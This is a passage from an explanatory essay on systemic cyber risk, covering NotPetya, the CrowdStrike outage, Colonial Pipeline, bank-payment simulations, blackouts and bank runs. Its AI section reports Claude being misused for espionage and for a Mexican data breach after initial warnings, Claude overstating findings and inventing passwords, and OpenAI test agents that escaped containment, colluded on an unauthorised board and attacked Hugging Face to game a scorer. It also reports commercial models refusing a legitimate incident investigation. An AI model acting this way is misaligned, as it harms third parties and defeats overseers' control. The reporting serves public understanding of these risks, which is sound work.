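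NotPetya was harder to stop than this because it could often spread from an unpatched machine to patched ones, as Crosignani and colleagues explain, so the patch Microsoft had released beforehand gave only partial protection. If patched machines in the example were half as easy to infect as unpatched ones, R would be about 1.65 and the outbreak would grow.

Many organisations had not installed the patch anyway. In May 2017, a month before NotPetya, another outbreak called WannaCry used the same flaw to infect up to 10,000 computers an hour. It caused about $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A month was too short for many companies to respond to this warning, and millions of machines still lacked the patch when NotPetya arrived.

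The formula also doesn't distinguish spread inside a company from spread between companies. A machine on Maersk's network could reach thousands of others at Maersk but few elsewhere, so R was probably very high inside the company and much lower outside it. NotPetya could still reach many companies because the tax program gave it many starting points at once, and most of the copying could then happen inside each victim's own network. With an R of 0.8, one starting point leads to five infected machines, and 10,000 starting points lead to 50,000.

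### One supplier, many customers

A fault in a shared supplier's software can reach many organisations without copying itself from one to another. CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon program monitors customers' computers for signs of hacking. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where a serious error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon new information about what to look for.

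At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security software. Falcon was built to take 20 input fields and the update had 21, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. The mismatch caused a memory error that crashed Windows, and many machines crashed again after restarting. CrowdStrike had released the update relying on tests it ran in March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

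By then about 8.5 million devices had crashed. Microsoft said these were under 1% of all Windows machines, but many were at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that could no longer start, and staff had to repair many of those by hand.

None of these computers infected another, so R was zero. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a faulty or compromised component. An infection has to spread from one victim to the next, which takes time and gives defenders a chance to stop it, but a faulty update can reach a hospital in London and an airport in Sydney within the same hour, even if the two have no connection. Model monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same AI model, creates the same kind of risk.

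Common-mode failure also makes backups much less useful than they look. Suppose a company has a main system and a backup, and each is down on one day in 1,000 for unrelated reasons. Both should be down on the same day only once in a million days, or about every 2,700 years. But if both run the same security program, and that program fails on one day in 10,000, the company will lose both about every 27 years. Buying a third system that runs the same program would hardly help. Maersk's 150 domain controllers had the same problem, because anything that could wipe one could wipe the rest.

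Suppliers can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few machines first. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99% would have gone an hour without the newest protection. That delay is usually worth accepting, but not always, because attackers can also move quickly.

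The faulty CrowdStrike update left customers' data intact. NotPetya's attackers also used a software supplier's updates, but they destroyed data. An attack that spread as widely as the CrowdStrike update and destroyed data as NotPetya did would be far worse than either.

### When customers have nowhere else to go

A cyberattack can also harm organisations whose computers it never reaches. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to the eastern United States, found a ransom note on one of the company's office computers. The control centre ordered a shutdown. Staff began at about 5:55 and had closed all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10, according to congressional testimony by Joseph Blount, then the company's chief executive.

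The ransomware was on the office network, which was separate from the one that ran the pipeline. News reports at the time said it had hit the billing system, so Colonial might have struggled to charge for the fuel it delivered. Blount said instead that the company shut down the pipeline to stop the ransomware from reaching its controls, if it had not already. The decision looks reasonable given how little anyone knew at five in the morning. But the precaution itself cut off the fuel, much as market makers who pull back to protect themselves can turn a fall in prices into a crash.

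The shutdown affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply, according to Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*. Filling stations ran short and prices rose. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the Justice Department later recovered (Tucker and Fox, 2021, *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*). The company restarted the pipeline on 12 May.

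Drivers made the shortage worse by filling up early. Suppose a region uses 100 units of fuel a day, gets 45 of them from one pipeline, and has 180 units in storage. If the pipeline closes, the stored fuel covers the daily shortfall of 45 units for four days, so a three-day closure causes no shortage. But if worried drivers buy 45% more than usual, the shortfall doubles to 90 units a day and the stored fuel runs out in two days.

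Most companies' customers have more alternatives than Colonial's did, which greatly reduces the harm when a supplier is attacked. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that the customers of eight large listed companies hit by NotPetya lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the eight companies themselves lost. The harm fell mostly on customers with few other suppliers. Many borrowed from their banks to get through it, which would have been much harder if the attack had disabled the banks too.

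However, the researchers found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on the eight victims' suppliers. In this case, dependence multiplied the losses but did not start a long cascade, in which each failure causes the next.

### If a large bank could not pay

Banks depend on each other more than most companies do, because each uses the money it receives during the day to make its own payments. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) estimated what would happen if a cyberattack stopped one large American bank from sending payments. The estimate used 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, which moved about $2.8 trillion on an average day. The five most active banks sent nearly half of that.

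For each day of the year, the economists supposed that one of the five banks could receive payments but not send any. Fedwire can credit a bank's account even when the bank's own computers are down, so that bank would accumulate money it normally passes on. The economists assumed that every other bank made the same payments as it actually had that day, and calculated each one's reserve balance that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its balance was more than two standard deviations below its average over the previous 30 days. For a bank that usually holds $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, the threshold would be $8 billion.

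On average, only 6% of the other institutions fell below their thresholds, but these included some of the largest, so they held 38% of bank assets. The journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the US financial system*, lowered the average to 31% of the network. The earlier paper also tried other scenarios:

| Scenario | Average effect on the banking system |
|---|---|
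| One top-five bank cannot pay for a day | 38% of other banks' assets impaired |
| Same, but other banks start hoarding cash | Impairment about 1% larger |
| Same, but the attack comes on the worst possible day | Impairment about 63% larger |
| A technology provider to several large and medium-sized banks fails for a day | 60% of bank assets impaired |
| One top-five bank cannot pay for five days | Almost 60% of other banks' assets impaired |

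The figure for the technology provider appears to include the provider's own customers, so some of that 60% is direct damage instead of spread.

In the hoarding scenario, a bank stopped sending payments for the rest of the day once the amount it had sent, minus the amount it had received, exceeded its 2018 peak. Hoarding barely changed the number of impaired banks because a bank that holds on to its cash protects its own balance but leaves others short. Hoarding had a bigger effect on payments. Banks that had not been attacked held back payments worth about three quarters of a day's US GDP, and with the attacked bank's own unsent payments the total could exceed 2.5 times daily GDP. Fedwire moves more than 30 times daily GDP on an ordinary day, so that total is roughly 7% of normal traffic. Whether the economy could cope with such a day depends on which payments are missing, and the researchers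 could not see what most of them were for.

An "impaired" bank here has an unusually low balance but is not bankrupt, and the Federal Reserve could lend to it overnight, which the simulation leaves out. But in 2018 banks held plenty of reserves and markets were mostly calm. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) found that the estimated impact was about 50% greater in February and March 2020, when the pandemic reached financial markets, than in the rest of that year.

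A real attack gives some reason for optimism. Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, studied one that forced a bank technology provider offline for several days. The provider's customers struggled to send payments, and other banks received less money than they expected, as in the simulation. But emergency plans at the banks and the provider cut the effect on payments by more than half. Banks that ran short borrowed or used their reserves to keep paying instead of hoarding, and being able to send payments after hours helped to prevent further spread. The banks might have behaved differently if they had suspected that the attackers were inside their own systems.

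### What limits the spread

Using different systems is the most direct protection against common-mode failure. Falcon also runs on Linux and macOS, but those machines don't use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. However, an organisation with two kinds of system has two sets of flaws to manage. It will probably have more small failures, but a much lower chance of losing everything at once.

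Separating networks reduces the number of contacts in the formula for R. NotPetya cost WPP, a British advertising group whose systems were not fully integrated, only about $15 million, while the food company Mondelez lost $180 million. The companies are in different businesses, so their losses aren't strictly comparable, but Crosignani and colleagues credit WPP's separate systems with limiting the damage. Separation helps less if managers don't trust it, as when Colonial shut its pipeline despite having separate networks.

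A backup helps only if the failure can't reach it. Maersk's surviving domain controller was useful because it happened to be offline. A company that wants the same protection has to keep a disconnected copy and occasionally check that it can rebuild its systems from that copy.

People can also do some of the work without computers. While Maersk's systems were down, its staff took orders by WhatsApp and personal email and kept records on paper, and the chairman said that volume fell by only 20%. Rosneft switched to backup systems and kept producing oil (Fortune, 2017). The American pipeline safety regulator alleged that Colonial, by contrast, had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting its pipeline by hand, and that this made the national disruption worse (Luczak, *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*).

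Paper is a poor substitute for computers in a hospital. For about a week, NotPetya cut off Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, from computers it used for cardiology, radiology and surgery. Its administrative systems were down for almost a month.

### Why recovery time matters more than the number of machines

The CrowdStrike update crashed more than 170 times as many computers as Maersk had to reinstall. But most of those computers needed only a small repair, whereas Maersk had to rebuild its network from almost nothing. By 29 July, ten days after the accident, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The ransomware at Colonial caused a national fuel shortage by keeping the company from safely restarting its pipeline for five days, without disabling the pipeline's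 controls.

Long outages do more damage per day than short ones because stocks run out. In the fuel example, a three-day closure causes no shortage, while a six-day closure leaves the region 90 units short. Banks have a similar problem with cash. In the simulation by Eisenbach and colleagues, the banking system was short of $122 billion after one day and $1 trillion after five, about eight times as much. By then 37% of institutions would have had negative balances. The central bank could lend them money, but if the attack had corrupted a bank's records, the bank still wouldn't know which customers it had to pay.

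The most important machines are the ones everything else depends on to restart. Maersk could replace thousands of PCs, but it could do little with them until it had a domain controller. An attacker who wanted a long outage would therefore care more about whether the victim could rebuild than about how many computers they hit.

The number of victims still matters, because they compete for help. Maersk brought in IT staff from around the world and the consulting firm Deloitte, and had up to 600 people at a time working at its recovery centre in Britain. If 1,000 companies of that size each needed as many people in the same week, that would take 600,000 people, and many of the companies would have to wait. Damage that most victims could repair in ten days if hit separately might take months to repair if they were all hit at once.

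## How far has AI-driven hacking gone?

People carried out the attacks on Maersk and Colonial Pipeline. AI systems have since done most of the work in two hacking campaigns that people directed in 2025 and early 2026, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. The intruders obtained data and passwords in all three AI-driven attacks but did not shut down an essential service.

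### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored group's campaign against about 30 organisations in mid-September 2025. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days tracing the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

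People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way into a network, and the human operator spent two to 10 minutes checking the findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on the task. At those rates, one person could in principle supervise 20 or 30 break-ins at once.

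Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it may not remain one for long. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and one failure ends it. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete about 11% of its attempts, and raising that rate to 95% would let it complete about 60%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest gain in reliability could produce many more successful attacks.

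Anthropic itself estimated Claude's share, and the company has an interest in selling AI for cyber defence, which its report recommends. But few companies would invent a story in which their product was used to spy for a foreign government.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The Chinese group was well funded and professionally organised, but the next case apparently involved one person. Starting in December 2025, an unknown hacker used Claude, and at times ChatGPT, to steal 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data from Mexican government agencies, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026). Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

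ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* reports the loss of more than 195 million taxpayer records and says Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the number of records is not the number of victims.

Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that discovered the breach, published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). It therefore had a reason to make the story sound big. The state of Jalisco and Mexico's electoral institute denied any breach of their systems, Dataconomy reported. But Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, so the hacking seems real, though its extent is disputed.

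Gambit found the breach because the hacker's conversations with Claude were publicly available online. A more careful criminal, running a freely downloadable model on their own computer, might have left nothing to find. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent attackers who were careless or used monitored products. The Mexican systems had at least 20 security weaknesses, so the breach is better evidence that AI makes it easy to steal from neglected systems than that it can defeat good defences.

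### Restricting the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers then used the model to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

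In September, OpenAI similarly said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Restrictions like these keep the best models away from someone like the Mexican hacker, but only until another developer releases a model that is just as good. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as the ones OpenAI was testing that summer. Restricting customers' access also doesn't control what a model does inside the company that built it.

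### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in which an agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and was relying on isolated virtual computers to contain the agents.

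Some of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. During the incident, agents discussed tasks with each other, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then took part in the attack.

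The agents were apparently just trying to pass a test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right flags by cheating, but they had read the paper describing the test and expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the flags. They started looking for ways to fool it, and the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Both accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass the test, though OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to their tasks.

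The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and much of the activity stopped the next day when many of the agents' runs ended. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not trace its security alerts to them until 19 July, and it connected them to the Hugging Face attack a day later.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, passwords and access keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models and datasets on the site, and says the company checked the software it distributes and found it clean. Many organisations download files from Hugging Face, so a corrupted file could have spread the way NotPetya did through a Ukrainian tax program. The agents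 also took over an application on Modal, another AI cloud platform, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

In the Chinese and Mexican cases, a person misused Claude to steal data, but nobody had asked for the break-in at Hugging Face. The usual defences against misuse, such as refusing malicious requests and banning accounts, would not have helped there, because there was no malicious request and no customer to ban. A government also cannot deter such an attack by threatening someone with prison.

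Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. That is reassuring about this incident, but agents that will ignore their limits for a test score may well ignore them in future for something more important.

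The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They said the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they described these agents as often unreliable, so the headcounts are approximate. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation lists how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how far the security breach extended among the questions they did not examine.

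### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

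The US government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier, in two notices that seemed to conflict. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The notices may be compatible, because a weakness that poses little danger to ordinary people this month could still expose secrets that must be kept for decades. But the confusion rattled markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026).

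Neither company reported an attack that used the weaknesses, and outsiders can't judge how bad the weaknesses are without the names of the algorithms. They look slow to repair because the flaws are in the mathematics, so every program that uses an affected algorithm has to switch to another one. A supplier can fix a flaw in a single program by sending out an update. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now and have moved it up to the first half of 2027. Even these companies, which found the problem, need months, so a regional hospital will probably need much longer.

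### What AI changes for an attacker

Lower costs make smaller victims worth attacking. Suppose an attempt on a small hospital has a 2% chance of earning a $200,000 ransom, for an average return of $4,000. Criminals who would have to spend $20,000 on skilled labour won't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack makes money on average, even if the AI is no better at hacking than the people it replaced.

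AI also changes the speed and scale of attacks. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, who moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. Claude worked for hours on tasks that needed only minutes from each of the Chinese group's operators, so the group could pursue many targets at once. The Mexican case suggests that one person can now do what used to take a team, though nobody knows how skilled that attacker was.

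Officials and companies expect AI-driven hacking to get worse quickly. In June 2026, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking countries warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning and singled out hospitals and water treatment plants as targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products, but they were also warning about their own technology.

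An AI agent still can't send commands to equipment that isn't connected to any network. But people often overestimate how isolated their equipment is. OpenAI meant to keep its test computers off the internet, but the agents reached it anyway.

Attacking a particular plant also takes knowledge of that plant. To cut off a city's water for a week, an attacker would need to understand the water plant's pumps and safety systems, and what the staff could do by hand. AI could read stolen manuals much faster than a person, but it couldn't rehearse on the real plant. The AI's made-up results would also be a bigger problem in a plant, because a wrong command might only trigger a safety shutdown and alert the staff.

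AI doesn't give anyone a reason to cause a blackout. Most criminals want money, and governments have to worry about retaliation. The Hugging Face incident shows that an attack can happen without a human motive, but if agents trying to pass a test caused lasting damage, it would be largely by accident.

### Do defenders gain more?

The same models can find flaws for defenders, who have some advantages. A software company can examine its own code before anyone else sees it and test it as often as it likes without worrying about getting caught. When it fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the fix is protected, and any attacker relying on that flaw has to find another. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws and its maker finds most of them first, attackers will eventually run short.

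In their August letter, the companies argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years, and they called the present a "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Restricting the strongest models gives defenders more time to fix these weaknesses. The cryptography findings are a good example of how this should work, provided that no attacker had already found the same weaknesses.

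Hugging Face's experience supports both sides. AI helped it spot the intrusion, then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines. Claude's safeguards, meanwhile, had failed to stop the Chinese group and the Mexican hacker. AI companies could fix much of this by approving trusted defenders before an emergency.

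A harder problem is that many organisations install fixes late, as they did before NotPetya. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, and AI could cut the time they need to exploit it.

To see who would suffer most, suppose an organisation installs a fix at a steady rate, so that half of the remaining machines get it in each period. The share still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the number of days it takes to fix half of them:

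| Time to fix half of the machines | Exposed to an attacker who needs 30 days | Exposed to an attacker who needs one day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1% | 79% |
| 30 days | 50% | 98% |
| 1 year | 94% | 99.8% |

Faster attackers do the most harm to organisations that currently patch quickly, because their speed was protecting them. An old water plant that takes a year to patch was already exposed. For the plant, the bigger change is that many more people now have the means to attack it. It may also struggle to patch faster, since operators often can't stop critical equipment to install an update, and some of it is so old that nobody makes updates for it any more.

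AI will probably help defenders more than attackers at companies that write their own software and have staff to maintain it, but help attackers more where systems are neglected. If most hospitals and water plants run neglected systems, AI would probably leave them more exposed even if it helped defenders more on average.

### How far is this from disabling an essential service?

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated cyberattack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Vicens (2026) reported in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* that the state's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change how they used water, and that the attacks resembled earlier ones officials had blamed on hackers linked to Iran. Investigators were still looking for the source on 30 July, according to the Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated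 as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). The attacks have not been tied to AI, but they show that attackers can hit dozens of utilities in two days without causing a known water shortage.

How much further AI-driven hacking would have to go to cause a disaster depends on the kind of attack. Destroying data would be a fairly short step. The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level access to several groups of servers, and an attacker with that access could probably have done a lot of damage by wiping them. To match NotPetya, the attacker would also need a way to reach thousands of organisations at once.

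The massive brownout that Hinton expects by the end of 2027 would be much harder. AI agents would have to reach the equipment that controls the power supply, understand it well enough to shut it down, and keep it down for longer than the staff would need to restart it. AI agents did none of this in the espionage campaign, in Mexico or at Hugging Face.

But an attacker may not need to control the equipment to stop it, as Colonial Pipeline's precautionary shutdown showed. AI agents can already break into office networks. If they broke into those of several fuel or power companies in the same week, frightened managers might shut down the equipment themselves.

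## Could one failure spread to finance, power and communications together?

In one account of Hinton's forecast, an AI-powered attack on the electricity supply also brings down the world financial system. For that to happen, the blackout would have to reach several financial centres and outlast the backup power at banks, exchanges and telephone networks. Blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025 each cut off tens of millions of people within minutes, but the core of the financial system kept working both times. A loss of trust in banks might be more dangerous than a loss of power, because depositors can move their money even when every computer is running normally.

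### Two blackouts that nobody intended

A joint American and Canadian investigation traced the 2003 blackout to FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August, the alarm software in its control room stopped working, and the operators didn't notice for more than an hour. From 3:05, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company should have trimmed, and switched off one after another. Their load moved to other lines and overloaded them. Another major line failed just before 4:06, and within about eight minutes some 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had no power.

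Most people who lost power in the 2003 North American blackout got it back within two days, but parts of the United States waited four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for over a week. Cleveland's water pumps stopped. Researchers later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City, and the investigation's report cited estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

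The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with excessive voltage. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations in the grid and gaps in voltage control. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, and engineers needed 12 hours to restore power in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E found that the rest of Europe was unaffected, apart from a small area of southern France. At least seven people died in Spain and one in Portugal, according to Sizzltek's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Spain's main employers' group put the cost at about €1.6 billion.

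Nobody attacked either grid. This is worrying because an attacker might only have to start a cascade on a day when a grid is already weak. But the automatic disconnections that spread the blackouts also protected the equipment. Most power stations switched off before anything burned out, so engineers had working machines to restart.

### How long do other services last without the grid?

Backup power varies a lot between countries and companies, but these are typical arrangements:

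| Service | Usual backup |
|---|---|
| Central banks' payment systems | Generators, plus a second site in another area |
| Large data centres | Batteries for a few minutes, then generators with one to three days of fuel |
| Mobile phone masts | Batteries for two to eight hours |
| Card terminals in shops | A few hours of battery, but often none for the till or the internet connection |
| Cash machines | Often none |

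A 16-hour blackout is therefore long enough to cut off many phones but too short to stop a well-run data centre. Spain's experience fits this. TARGET, the system that eurozone banks use to pay each other, worked normally that day, according to UNN's *Blackout in the west of the EU*. Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025), in *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*, attribute this to backup systems that regulators require. Retail payments fell sharply, mainly because shops had no backup and could not sell anything.

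BBVA Research's *The blackout in real time* (2025) found that card spending by BBVA's customers in the affected areas was 41 percentage points below normal, but recovered strongly over the following days. According to CaixaBank Research, total spending across the whole country, by all means of payment, fell 15%. Banco de España's *How do we pay when the power goes out?* reports that some cash machines with battery power ran out of banknotes, while others shut down with cash still inside. Banks and cash-delivery companies restocked the machines over the next two days.

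Payments can also fail while the power is on. In July 2022, a faulty network change at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit card payments failed across the country because the payment company Interac relied on Rogers. A second network supplier would have kept payments working, and Interac later added one. Communications are probably the most vulnerable of the three systems, because phone masts have much less backup power than banks, and a bank's generators don't help customers who can't connect to it.

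A stock market can close for days without causing a disaster. American exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Dow fell 7% on the day they reopened and 14% over that week, but returned to its old level within about two months. Firms still have to pay their debts while a market is closed, though, and since they can't sell shares to raise money, they have to borrow or sell something else in a market that is still open. In 2001 the Federal Reserve lent banks enormous sums to get them through the week.

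That rescue needed a working payment system. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes this point in the teaching slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If attackers disabled payments during a crisis, the central bank might have the money to stop the crisis but no way to deliver it. A power failure alone would probably not disable payments, because the attackers would have to disable the backups too. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worries that AI could help them do that, according to Axios' *The Big One*.

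### What does it take to restart a grid?

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers have to begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric dams. They use one of these to power a line to a bigger station, then connect just enough customers to use what the two produce. If they connect too many at once, the small grid collapses. They build several of these small grids and join them once they are synchronized.

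Spain also drew power from France and Morocco. Even with that help, it had restored only about 55% of supply by 22:55, more than ten hours after the collapse. A blackout across all of Europe would leave no neighbours with power to share, so it would last longer as well as affecting more people.

An attack would slow all this down, because engineers could not be sure that their instruments were accurate or that the hackers had gone. The best-known case is still fairly reassuring. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and worked the switches by hand, restoring power to everyone within about six hours, though the control systems took months to repair. A company that has replaced most of those staff with automation might take longer to restore power.

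Destroying equipment would be the most effective way to cause a long blackout, because large transformers are built to order and a replacement can take two years or more. After a few days, even undamaged services would start to fail as their generators ran out of diesel, since hospitals, data centres and phone companies would all need fuel from the same lorries.

### A model of sudden collapse

Telephone networks need electricity, and grid operators need communications to control their equipment. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues showed mathematically how this sort of mutual dependence could make a system collapse suddenly. Their model works as follows:

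1. Take two networks of the same size, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Pair each point in one with a point in the other, so that if either fails, both do.
2. Knock out some points in the grid at random. Their partners in the communications network fail too.
3. Some surviving points have now lost their connection to the largest group still standing in their own network. They fail as well, and so do their partners.
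4. Repeat until nothing else fails.

Suppose each point has *k* links on average, placed at random, and a share *p* of the grid survives the initial damage. The share that still works at the end, *P*, solves one of these equations:

one network alone: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

two linked networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a point still has a path to the largest group. A point in linked networks needs such a path in both of them, so the chance is squared. With four links per point, the results are:

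| Initially knocked out | Still working, one network alone | Still working, linked networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and collapses completely only when 75% of it has gone. The linked networks look only slightly worse at first, then collapse completely when the damage reaches between 38% and 40%. An operator who had seen them survive damage of 10% and 30% would have little warning of the collapse.

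Engineers have several objections to the model. It assumes that anything cut off from the largest group fails, but a town with its own power station can keep running after it loses the national grid. Electricity also flows through every available line, so an overload can cause a failure hundreds of kilometres away instead of next door. Communications equipment has batteries, but the model doesn't include time, so it can't represent the hours of backup that protected Spain's payment systems.

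In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues tested the model against more realistic simulations of a power grid. In all but the most extreme case, stronger links between power and communications made the grid safer, because operators could use the information to stop a cascade. Buldyrev's group also found that the collapse becomes gradual again when fewer points depend on the other network.

So the percentages in the table are a poor guide to when a real grid would fail. The model may describe a restart better than the initial collapse. Once the batteries are empty, engineers need phones to coordinate the restart, but the phones won't work until power is restored.

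### How false news or an outage could start a bank run

Banks lend out most of the money that people deposit with them. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 billion. It has $15 billion in cash and $90 billion in loans that borrowers will eventually repay in full, but the loans fetch only 80 cents on the dollar in a hurried sale. If depositors withdraw $35 billion, the bank pays out its cash and sells $25 billion of loans to raise the other $20 billion. It then has $65 billion of loans and owes $65 billion, so any further withdrawals would make it insolvent.

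A depositor who expects less than 35% of deposits to be withdrawn can safely leave their money in the bank, but one who expects more should withdraw before the others do. Either expectation can come true because depositors act on it, so a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. In June 2014, anonymous messages claimed that First Investment Bank in Bulgaria was in trouble. Customers withdrew about $550 million within hours, and the bank survived with government support.

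Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, had real losses. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the morning of 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. The two sums came to about 85% of its deposits. Customers of Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had withdrawn about $17 billion over ten days.

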